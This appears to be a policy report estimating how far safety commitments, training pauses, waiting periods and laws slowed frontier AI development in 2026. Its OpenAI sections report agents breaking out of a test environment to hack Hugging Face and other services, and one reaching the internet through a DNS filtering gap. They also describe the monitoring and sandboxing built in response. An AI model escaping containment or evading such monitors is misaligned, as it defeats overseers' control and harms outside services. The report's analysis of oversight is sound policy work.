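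The extra computing needed to run safeguards slows development only if it is taken from research. If half of a company's computing serves customers, a 23.7% overhead on all of it would use computing equal to about 12% of the company's total, enough for many experiments. A 0.9% overhead would use less than 0.5% of the total.

The security standard may take more resources, mainly staff. Anthropic expected it to require 5 to 10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. A company with valuable secrets would employ many of those people anyway, so the share due to the policy is unknown.

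### The RSP as a forcing function

In 2023, Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of policies that require safeguards at capability thresholds. He wrote that one of their main goals was to create forcing functions, which are public requirements that make an organisation finish safety work sooner than it otherwise would. A substantial voluntary pause was not a main goal. He expected companies to work hard on safeguards because falling short of a standard they had publicly linked to safety would be embarrassing.

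Karnofsky's best example is the defence against jailbreaks. He believes that Anthropic would not have achieved its level of protection without something very much like the RSP. Its researchers prioritised the classifiers largely because of the policy. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the company's products, other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners who sold the models on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities, and a published goal with the leadership's support made it easier to get their help.

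This is the closest case so far to a requirement leading a company to a technique it would otherwise have neglected, which was the step missing from the argument from RLHF. But the technique is a filter, which doesn't make the model more capable. The filter let Anthropic release Opus 4 sooner than the same rule would have allowed without it, but a company with no such rule could have released the model without the filter.

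How much sooner the filter arrived is also uncertain. Anthropic (2026) noted that some other companies had built similar classifiers for biological weapons. They may have copied Anthropic, responded to their own frameworks, or seen the same need independently. Karnofsky was unsure that jailbreak protection deserved all the effort it received, and conceded that the researchers might otherwise have done more useful work.

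He described the policy's effect on security as mixed. It led Anthropic to hire more security staff, which he thought was good, and to concentrate on protecting the model weights, which he was less sure about. He worried that the company had neglected many smaller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats. A deadline can speed up the safety work it covers by delaying other safety work.

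The policy worked worst at the next level, ASL-4, which was expected to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would need this protection within about two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve it in time without pausing development, "potentially for years", or restricting the company's models so severely that the effect would be similar. The urgency that had helped with ASL-3 disappeared, and staff could either gamble on approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

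Karnofsky also felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities. Finding that a model had crossed the threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop while its competitors carried on. He didn't think this pressure had led the company to make any unreasonable judgements. His account deserves some weight because it is unflattering to his employer, but it also supports the change he was arguing for.

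He concluded that a forcing function works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. If he is right, requirements speed up safeguards most when companies can meet them without stopping development, and a much stricter requirement may produce less safety work per day of delay.

### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It kept the ASL-3 protections but removed the language implying that Anthropic would stop developing or deploying models if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. The stronger security standard became a recommendation for the whole industry. In place of the old commitments, Anthropic promised regular reports on its models' risks and a public roadmap of nonbinding safety goals, on which it would grade its own progress.

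Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- It could not tell clearly when a model crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower studies had not shown that the risk was high.
- Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so a threshold was unlikely to prompt the joint action that Anthropic had hoped for.
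- Some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND had described its highest security level as "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have made ASL-4 easy to meet by defining it loosely, but said this would undermine the policy's purpose. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The old policy had contained a clause that could relax its requirements if rivals did not adopt similar ones.

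Critics disagreed about how much had been lost. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust*, a commentary published the same year, argued that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but preferred that the company change the policy openly rather than quietly break it later. An angrier commenter on Karnofsky's post said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that he had warned them Anthropic would change the ASL-4 security rules before it had to meet them. One employee replied that the old text had clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, and that he considered whether the company might later change the text a separate question.

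A requirement will seldom delay a company that can remove it when it becomes burdensome. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on balance supported dropping the commitment, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. They still worried that this made the release of a dangerous model more likely, since breaking an explicit promise would have attracted much more scrutiny than publishing an unfavourable risk report.

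### Requirements that disappear before they apply

These revisions create a selection effect, because observers can measure delays only from requirements that were still in force when a model triggered them. Suppose a company's policy contains four requirements that would delay its models by 0, 5, 30 and 200 days, and the company removes any requirement that would cause a delay of more than 10 days. An observer would see delays of 0 and 5 days, an average of 2.5, and might conclude that safety requirements cause little delay. The average for the four original requirements was almost 59 days.

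Anthropic has changed several requirements shortly before or after they became difficult to meet.

| Date | Change | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Maximum time between evaluations rose from three months to six | The latest evaluations had finished three days late |
| By May 2025 | Promise to define ASL-4 before reaching ASL-3 dropped | Anthropic was about to launch its first ASL-3 model |
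| 14 May 2025 | Security standard excluded all sophisticated insiders | Opus 4 launched eight days later |
| 24 February 2026 | Threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work replaced by a higher one | Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written that it was becoming hard to rule out |
| 24 February 2026 | Implied pause and unilateral ASL-4 security requirement dropped | Leadership saw a reasonable chance of needing them within two years |

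The timing doesn't prove that Anthropic made these changes to avoid delay. The company said the longer interval would prevent rushed, poor-quality evaluations. About its promise to define ASL-4, a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and that changes went through a defined process that includes board approval. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that the company had not drawn enough attention to the change. Karnofsky had been pushing for what became version 3.0 since February 2025, long before the latest models existed.

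Some of the changes may also have saved very little time. A model that crossed the old research threshold would have needed ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risks for Claude Opus 4.6 anyway. But if Karnofsky's estimate was right, the ASL-4 requirement would have caused by far the longest delay of any requirement in the policy.

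A company can also avoid a burdensome requirement without rewriting it, by interpreting it leniently. Anthropic read the ASL-3 misuse standard as requiring "significant obstacles" to the most likely routes to harm. It acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly, but argued that the policy did not require measures whose burden was out of proportion to their benefits. This reading may be sensible, but it also makes the standard less likely to cause a delay.

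The selection effect matters less for judging how voluntary frameworks have affected the pace of development so far, because companies' ability to revise them is part of why they have caused little visible delay. But the record of these frameworks will tend to understate the delay from a requirement that a company could not change. ASL-3 is still useful evidence about such a requirement, since a model did trigger it and Anthropic kept it in force. It suggests that misuse filters need not cause much delay when a company prepares them months in advance. It provides almost no evidence about how much protecting weights from a determined government would slow development.

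### Restricted access in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's skill at hacking, limiting access through a programme called Project Glasswing. This is the clearest case of Anthropic holding back a model, but the RSP did not require it, and the company had already weakened that policy. Version 2.2 of the RSP had listed hacking as an ability to keep assessing and mentioned phased releases as an option, but set no threshold or required safeguards. Version 3.0 left hacking out, as Williams and Freund noted.

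On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model, much like one of the temporary measures in version 2.2. The public got a model of this class 63 days after Anthropic's partners did, and 105 days after staff began using the early version of Mythos Preview.

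The delay affected only the release date, since Anthropic had reached this level of ability by February. Safety concerns may not explain all 63 days, because Fable 5 was a different model and some of the time may have gone into further training or preparing the product. The safeguards also meant that customers in June still got answers from a weaker model on some subjects.

The restriction probably did little to slow Anthropic's later models, because its own researchers could keep using Mythos Preview while the public had no access. A rule would delay the next generation of models only if it limited that internal use or the training of new models.

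## Training pauses and waiting periods

Between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training new models, and Anthropic also agreed to wait before using new models in its research. OpenAI stopped work after two security failures and because its Astra model had become very good at hacking. Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run without any such trigger. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is the longest with a stated length, but forecasters expect it to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

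### OpenAI's stops in July and August

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution with tighter restrictions, then decided project by project what could resume.

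OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. During that time it isolated its research systems more strictly, attacked them to look for weaknesses, and extended its monitoring. It did not give the dates of the pause.

A separate delay began after 6 August, when OpenAI decided it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattack skills. The next day, the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause on any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The pause had no single end date because each project could resume once engineers had moved it to a secure enough environment. On 18 August, a significant number of projects were still waiting. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first, so capabilities research probably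 waited longest.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold after the two-week pause, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August. The hold lasted at least four weeks if it began straight after the July incident, but the run lost much less time if it was only due to begin in mid-August. OpenAI did not say when the run would otherwise have started. The larger runs it held back were for future versions of Astra, so holding them could not have delayed the version it was about to release.

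By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The model had launched by 11 September, when Siddiqui (2026) described the demand for it in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Astra was still unreleased when OpenAI made the Critical finding, so the finding delayed the release by five weeks at most. The delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI would have needed some of that time to finish and test the model anyway. The two-week pause, which covered some of Astra's training, may have added to the delay.

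Both safeguards and computing capacity limited access to Astra. Its users needed so much computing that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan, Siddiqui reported. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay was the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview for similar reasons in April but had not announced a slowdown in the model's development.

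### Costs that continue after a pause

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how many days it had lost. The statement is useful evidence that the stops disrupted research, although OpenAI was under criticism for a security failure and had a reason to stress how much it had given up.

One of the burdens on development is permanent, because OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts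 staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the inference it covers (running a model to produce answers or actions, as opposed to changing its weights). Reinforcement learning requires a lot of inference because the model attempts each task many times. If a 60-day run consisted entirely of inference, monitoring it with the same chips would lengthen it to 72 days. That is nearly as much extra time as the two-week pause, and monitoring would lengthen the next run as well. Real runs also spend time updating the weights, so the increase would be smaller. The computing needed for monitoring may also fall, as it did for Anthropic's misuse classifiers.

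OpenAI tested the protections it was already using in its products and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, a rule applying the same protections to research could have spared the company its two-week pause. This is some of the more direct evidence that safety work can speed up development, because the safeguards already existed and the pause actually happened. However, it relies on tests that OpenAI ran itself after the incident, and the finding about Astra would have slowed some of the work anyway.

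### The pause in September

The improvements in August did not prevent another failure. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run reached the public internet and used a chatbot service. OpenAI had meant to give the agent only an offline copy of the web, but the agent found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use.

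OpenAI stopped the affected run. It then decided to pause all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). Work on less capable models could continue. OpenAI would end the pause only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking the system again to look for other gaps.

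Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, with the models cut off from the internet. The wider pause may have been slightly shorter than 11 days, because OpenAI decided on it only after stopping the first run. The pause could not have affected the release of Astra, which customers already had.

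This stop was broader than the one in August, because it covered evaluation as well as training, and it followed a more specific failure. OpenAI had prepared a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the work was safe enough to proceed. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. When the agent reached the internet, the first assumption proved false, and OpenAI no longer had a valid argument for continuing.

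A written safety case can therefore shorten a pause as well as cause one, since engineers can use it to identify which assumption failed and what to fix before they restart. The 11-day pause was shorter than the two-week one, but OpenAI had also spent much of August building the controls and monitoring it needed in September, so the comparison is weak evidence of the value of the document itself.

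By November, sandboxing (running models in closed-off environments) and monitoring had become part of OpenAI's general approach. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes this approach from training to release.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic moved the planned start of pretraining for its next generation of models from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). The delay did not affect the models Anthropic was already selling.

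The company used the time for security and alignment. It repaired more than 18,000 security flaws in its own software and built tightly controlled computer clusters from which its models would be harder to steal, Gangwar reported. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

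Besides the later start, that transfer took labour away from capabilities research. A hundred people working for six weeks do 600 person-weeks of work, or more than 11 years of work for one person. The actual loss was probably smaller, because some of them would have had less to do without a pretraining run to prepare. It could also last longer than six weeks if they stay in their new jobs.

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. The hold has no set end date. It can delay releases, but it does not stop Anthropic's staff from developing or using models.

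*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised $81 billion. A newly listed company has a reason not to tell investors that its next product will be late, so the delay is more likely to have been real. But Amodei was also arguing for legislation, and the delay helped him present Anthropic as a company that follows its own advice.

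### Which stops followed a written rule

Only one of the stops clearly followed a requirement the company had written in advance. The table lists the reason for each measure separately from the condition for ending it.

| Measure | Reason | Condition for ending it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning | Decision after the Hugging Face incident | Stronger security and wider monitoring |
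| OpenAI's pause on less secure Astra work, from 7 August | Written requirement for models that may be Critical | Each project meets the stricter security standard |
| OpenAI's hold on its largest training run, until 28 August | Decision to raise standards for training | New safety and security requirements in place |
| OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October | Failed assumption in a safety case, then a wider decision | Gap closed and further security tests completed |
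| Anthropic's pretraining delay, from November | Decision to require a higher standard | Enough progress on security and alignment, in January at the earliest |
| Anthropic's hold on general releases | Decision announced on 30 November | Better misuse filters |

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the company to slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards. This is the best example from 2026 of a capability threshold restricting development as well as release. The threshold's separate effect is hard to measure because OpenAI was already strengthening the same systems after the Hugging Face incident. Some of the projects that stopped on 7 August might have stopped anyway.

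OpenAI went beyond its written framework when it paused for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold for longer. It acknowledged that it needed a broader approach and planned to revise the framework. The decisions also led to new rules, including the monitoring requirement, which will apply to later models whether or not there is another incident. A voluntary pause can therefore lead to requirements that affect a company's pace long after the pause ends.

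Anthropic's case is almost the reverse. Nine months after it dropped the implied commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, it delayed pretraining. The commitment can't have caused the delay, and dropping it did not prevent one. But nothing obliges Anthropic to make the same choice next time, and outsiders have no fixed standard for judging whether it is ready to resume in January.

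### How a waiting period works

A waiting period is more predictable than any of these stops because the company knows its length before training begins. Amodei's proposed law would keep a significantly more capable model out of research on its successors for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend that period substantially. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period lasts 14 days.

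The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model builds its successor, which builds another, without human involvement or understanding. Companies already use AI for many smaller parts of this work, such as writing code to filter training data. Amodei considered it dangerous to automate the process fully, and a wait limits how quickly one model can contribute to the next. Gould and Bostock quote him comparing the rule to "a control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

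The effect of a waiting period depends on what it forbids and when it begins. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes one version. During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. For each one it wants to use, it sends an outside auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights. Staff may then test the checkpoint for safety, but may not use it for anything else inside the company until the waiting period has passed. The wait could start at 10 days and rise to 90, since some problems take longer to find in more capable models.

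With the hash, an auditor can easily check when the developer registered the weights and whether it later changed them. The developer may continue training the model during the waiting period, but the resulting weights have a different hash and need their own waiting period.

If the rule instead let the waiting period start with an earlier, sufficiently similar checkpoint, part of the wait could overlap with training. For example, if a developer registered a checkpoint 10 days before training ended, staff would have to wait only 4 days after training under a 14-day rule. How similarity is judged would then matter a great deal, as it does when a company tests a near-final model and releases a slightly different one.

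The proposal deliberately does not restrict training. annawang argued that a rule blocking the next round of training would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing. annawang also argued that it would create an algorithmic overhang, in which researchers keep improving their methods while they wait and capabilities jump when training resumes. An overhang could plausibly follow Anthropic's delay, since its other research continues.

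If a wait applied only to large improvements, companies might divide them into small ones to avoid it. In annawang's version, the comparison is always with the last model that completed its wait, so small improvements add up and the developer has to wait once their total is substantial. Amodei's phrase "significantly greater capabilities" could work the same way, but a law would have to specify that comparison.

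### How the forecasting model works

Estimates of how long these measures delay AI development come from the AI Futures Project's computer model of AI progress. The model's central quantity is effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods. If researchers find a method that gives the same result with half the computing power, effective compute doubles. More effective compute produces better AI, which speeds up the search for better methods.

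The model therefore needs an estimate of how much effective compute each level of ability requires. The first level is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes three ways to estimate when AI will reach this level.

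The original method extrapolates METR's time horizons, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Lifland and colleagues call its weaknesses "huge". Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Forecasters also disagree about whether the horizon will grow faster than exponentially, which greatly affects the predicted dates.

Their preferred method uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They estimate how long it takes for uplift minus one to double, then extend the trend. In a hypothetical example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today, uplift minus one is 0.5. Three doublings would raise it to 4, making engineers 5 times as fast. The third method uses AI companies' revenue.

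To estimate the effect of a rule, a forecaster runs a forecasting model with and without it and compares the dates on which AI reaches a later milestone. Lifland reported medians from wide ranges of possible outcomes and called the estimates for the 60-to-90-day wait highly uncertain. The difference between two dates may be more reliable than either date alone, because many errors affect both runs in the same way. An error about how much AI speeds up research does not cancel out, because a waiting period limits that speedup.

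The milestones are successive stages of the same process:

- **Full automation of AI research** requires an AI that is as good at this research as the best people.
- **Automation of nearly all white-collar work** requires an AI that outperforms top experts across most professions, so it comes later.
- **Superintelligence** comes last, when AI is far more capable than people.

A waiting period delays later milestones more because companies have to observe it more times before reaching them. The model also assumes the developer keeps to the wait throughout the takeoff, when AI takes over more and more of AI research. For the 60-to-90-day version, Lifland assumed the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement, which he described as generous. A law that covered only large improvements would probably cause less delay.

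### From days of waiting to days of delay

The next table compares the estimates by pass-through, which is the later delay for each day added. The delays come from Lifland and from Gould and Bostock. The last column comes from dividing those results, not from the model.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of 42 days, once | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | 5–7% |
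| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | about 100% |
| 14-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | about 200% |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | about 260% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | about 70–100% |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5–5 months | about 170–180% |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | 210% |

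The 42-day pretraining delay sets Anthropic back by only an estimated two to three days because its researchers can still improve their methods, run smaller experiments and train existing models further. When the large run starts in January, it can use what they have learned since November. The model will arrive later than planned but should be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

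A waiting period can have a pass-through above 100% because the percentage is the total delay divided by the length of a single wait, and a company would go through many waits on the way to superintelligence. Each wait adds less delay than its full length because research continues with the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind.

A simplified calculation shows how the two effects combine. If *n* is the number of new models before the milestone, *w* is the wait in days, and *s* is the speed of research with the old model as a fraction of its speed with the new one, then:

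delay = *n* × *w* × (1 − *s*)

If the old model lets researchers work two-thirds as fast as the new one would, a 14-day wait delays them by about 4.7 days. Three such waits would delay them by 14 days, six by 28 and eight by about 37, which match the three estimates for the 14-day rule. These numbers were chosen to fit the estimates, so the match is not evidence for them, but the example shows how a short wait, when repeated, could cause a much longer delay. With eight waits, the company would wait 112 days in total and delay superintelligence by about 37, or a third of a day for each day of waiting.

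The same calculation for a 60-day wait gives a total delay of 160 days before superintelligence, more than Gould and Bostock's 126. In their estimates, the longer wait causes less delay per day of waiting than the shorter one. One likely reason is that companies keep adding chips and people keep doing research during the extra months, and neither depends on having the newest model.

The value of *s* is very uncertain. If new models hardly speed up research, *s* is close to 1 and a waiting period barely delays development. Google's October finding of no significant overall acceleration from AI supports a value near 1, at least for work up to that time. OpenAI reported that its researchers were getting several days of work from AI agents for each day of their own, which suggests a larger effect, although more work does not always mean proportionally faster progress. Waiting periods should delay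 development more as AI does more of the research.

On these estimates, as Lifland points out, a 14-day wait observed throughout the takeoff slows development more than a single six-week delay in pretraining. But Anthropic has described the 14-day wait as an experiment, and the estimates assume that the developer continues it throughout the takeoff, when abandoning it would be most tempting. Dropping the wait early would remove much of its effect.

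### Whether six weeks is a long time

Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial because the companies are so close to one another. If a company leads by three months, six weeks is half of its lead. Amodei also argued that Anthropic has more influence on safety when it leads, because other companies then feel more pressure to copy its practices. If a delay made Anthropic lose its lead, the company could therefore lose some of that influence as well as time.

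The critics instead measure how much extra time the world gets to prepare for dangerous AI, and two or three days is trivial by that standard. Gould and Bostock compare the waiting periods with Amodei's goal. He wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Their figure of 126 days is about a third of one year.

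If each day of waiting delays superintelligence by 2.1 days (a pass-through of 210%), a company would need to wait about 174 days to delay it by a year. The wait would probably need to be longer, because pass-through seems to fall as the wait grows. The AI Futures Project has mentioned a much stricter rule, under which companies could do AI research only with AIs trained at least nine months earlier.

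Both sides can be right about the size of the delay, because six weeks may hurt Anthropic and still barely change when dangerous capabilities arrive, particularly if a competitor reaches them first. The pass-through estimate might also be too low, because a calculation based only on the later pretraining date would leave out the work of employees who moved to safety projects.

More fundamentally, Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much time safety requires. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks very low risk would require many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter, he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while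 trying to negotiate one.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will get others to match its standard. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and considers even Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate". If that is right, a six-week delay could be a real sacrifice and still be far too small to offset how much Anthropic speeds up the race.

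### Safety gates or limits on research computing

Amodei and his critics also disagree about what a stronger rule should restrict. He wants the government to be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. The AI Futures Project prefers compute caps, which limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research.

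A safety gate delays a company only if the company's safeguards are inadequate. This gives the company a reason to do safety work early, much as the Responsible Scaling Policy encouraged Anthropic to build its classifiers before it needed them. A compute cap slows careful and careless companies alike, so it gives them less reason to do safety work unless the law makes exceptions for that work.

But somebody has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and Lifland argued that disputes over these decisions are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so undeveloped. Events in 2026 support his argument. Anthropic could not tell clearly whether some of its models had crossed a threshold, and OpenAI's safety case relied on an internet restriction that did not work. Lifland still wanted governments to have the power to block dangerous models, because he trusted companies even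 less to weigh the public's interests against their own.

A compute cap avoids most of these judgements. A company that postpones a large training run can recover nearly all the lost time through other research. A cap restricts that research too, so it should have a higher pass-through than a delay to pretraining alone. Regulators would still have to define AI research and distinguish the computing it uses from the computing that serves customers. A company could try to label research computing as customer service, and researchers could look for methods that need less computing.

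An auditor can confirm that a developer waited a fixed period, such as 60 days, without deciding whether the model is safe, and the developer can use the time to test it. Someone must still decide which models are capable enough for the rule to apply. The wait also ends on schedule even if the tests find a serious problem, so Amodei proposed it alongside risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block the model.

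## Laws and government review

Most laws on frontier AI require developers to publish documents and report incidents, but let the company decide whether to release a model. The EU's rules can also hold up a release. But the US executive branch caused the two clearest government delays so far, both in June 2026 and without any AI safety law. Its actions took Claude Fable 5 offline for 19 days and held back the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 by up to 13 days.

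### What each law requires, and by when

| Law | Takes effect | Due by release | Due afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Risk assessment, outside evaluation in most cases, and a report to the EU's AI Office | Reports of serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework and a report on the new model | Incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
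| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar to SB 53, with a more detailed framework | Incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Incident reports as in SB 53; a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before starting training. The closest is an EU rule requiring developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training.

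The three state laws are disclosure laws. Under SB 53, a large developer (one with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year) must follow its published framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments, but no official has to approve it. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 was about $55 million a day, so the largest fine for one violation would equal less than half an hour's revenue.

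SB 53 can still delay a model indirectly. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model above some level of risk, the law makes that commitment binding. In August 2025, xAI released a model with a higher rate of dishonest answers than the company's framework seemed to allow. A similar release today might bring a fine, though the company could avoid it by changing its framework before the release.

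SB 53's release duties may not apply to many frontier models, because the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, cites Epoch AI's estimates that only three models had passed that level by May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less. The release duties would not have applied to those models, so the law probably did not delay them.

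New York's law is similar to California's. The Illinois law adds the first state requirement for independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Because the audit is yearly and covers the developer, developers don't have to wait for it before releasing a new model.

The EU's rules are more likely to affect a release date. They apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so they cover many more models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code of Practice, which sets out how to comply. Meta declined and must show that it complies in another way. Signatories must normally have independent evaluators test each new frontier model. Kodama and Chen note that the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release.

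Twenty business days is four weeks, while METR's evaluations take at least one to two weeks and some testers of OpenAI's o3 had only days. A company that would have allowed one week for testing could face a delay of up to three weeks, or no delay if the testing runs alongside other work on the release. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. The first exception may favour companies that improve their models in small steps.

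The Commission can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93 of the AI Act, which the states cannot do. It can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or up to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. But enforcement was not due to start until August 2026, so earlier releases show only how companies behaved without the threat of a fine.

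### Why the disclosure laws have had so little effect

CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six state bills, and found that the most demanding ones failed while those that matched what companies were already doing became law.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and would have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. Experts told CSIS that European supporters of AI safety rules would have found the bill too burdensome at the time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes the shutdown requirement.

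Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation. Legislators removed the requirement from both bills before the final text, but Illinois kept its version.

The strictest requirements never became law, which creates the same selection effect as Anthropic's changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. Capabilities have kept improving quickly under SB 53. This suggests that writing existing practice into law causes little delay, but it is weak evidence about what SB 1047 would have done.

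### Products that reached Europe late

Some AI products reached Europeans months after Americans, and people who say that regulation slows AI often cite these delays. The best-known cases involve privacy and competition law rather than safety requirements.

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Gap | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | Almost 4 months | Ireland's privacy regulator had not received the information it wanted |
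| Meta AI, an assistant in Meta's apps | 27 September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | Almost 18 months | The Irish regulator asked Meta to delay training on Europeans' posts |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | 28 October 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 5 months | Apple cited the Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | 25 September 2024 | Licence excluded EU users | No launch date | Meta cited an unpredictable regulatory environment |

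Meta said in 2024 that its difficulty was with privacy rules on training data, not the AI Act. All four products came out before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Companies may have been cautious because they knew the Act was coming, but none of them was waiting to finish a safety evaluation that the Act required.

These gaps also overstate the delay to the frontier. Bard and Meta AI already had users elsewhere, so their late European launches delayed release in only one market. Such a delay could slow later models only by reducing the developer's revenue, feedback or access to useful training data. Meta's case comes closest to a loss of training data, because the regulator's request concerned the training itself.

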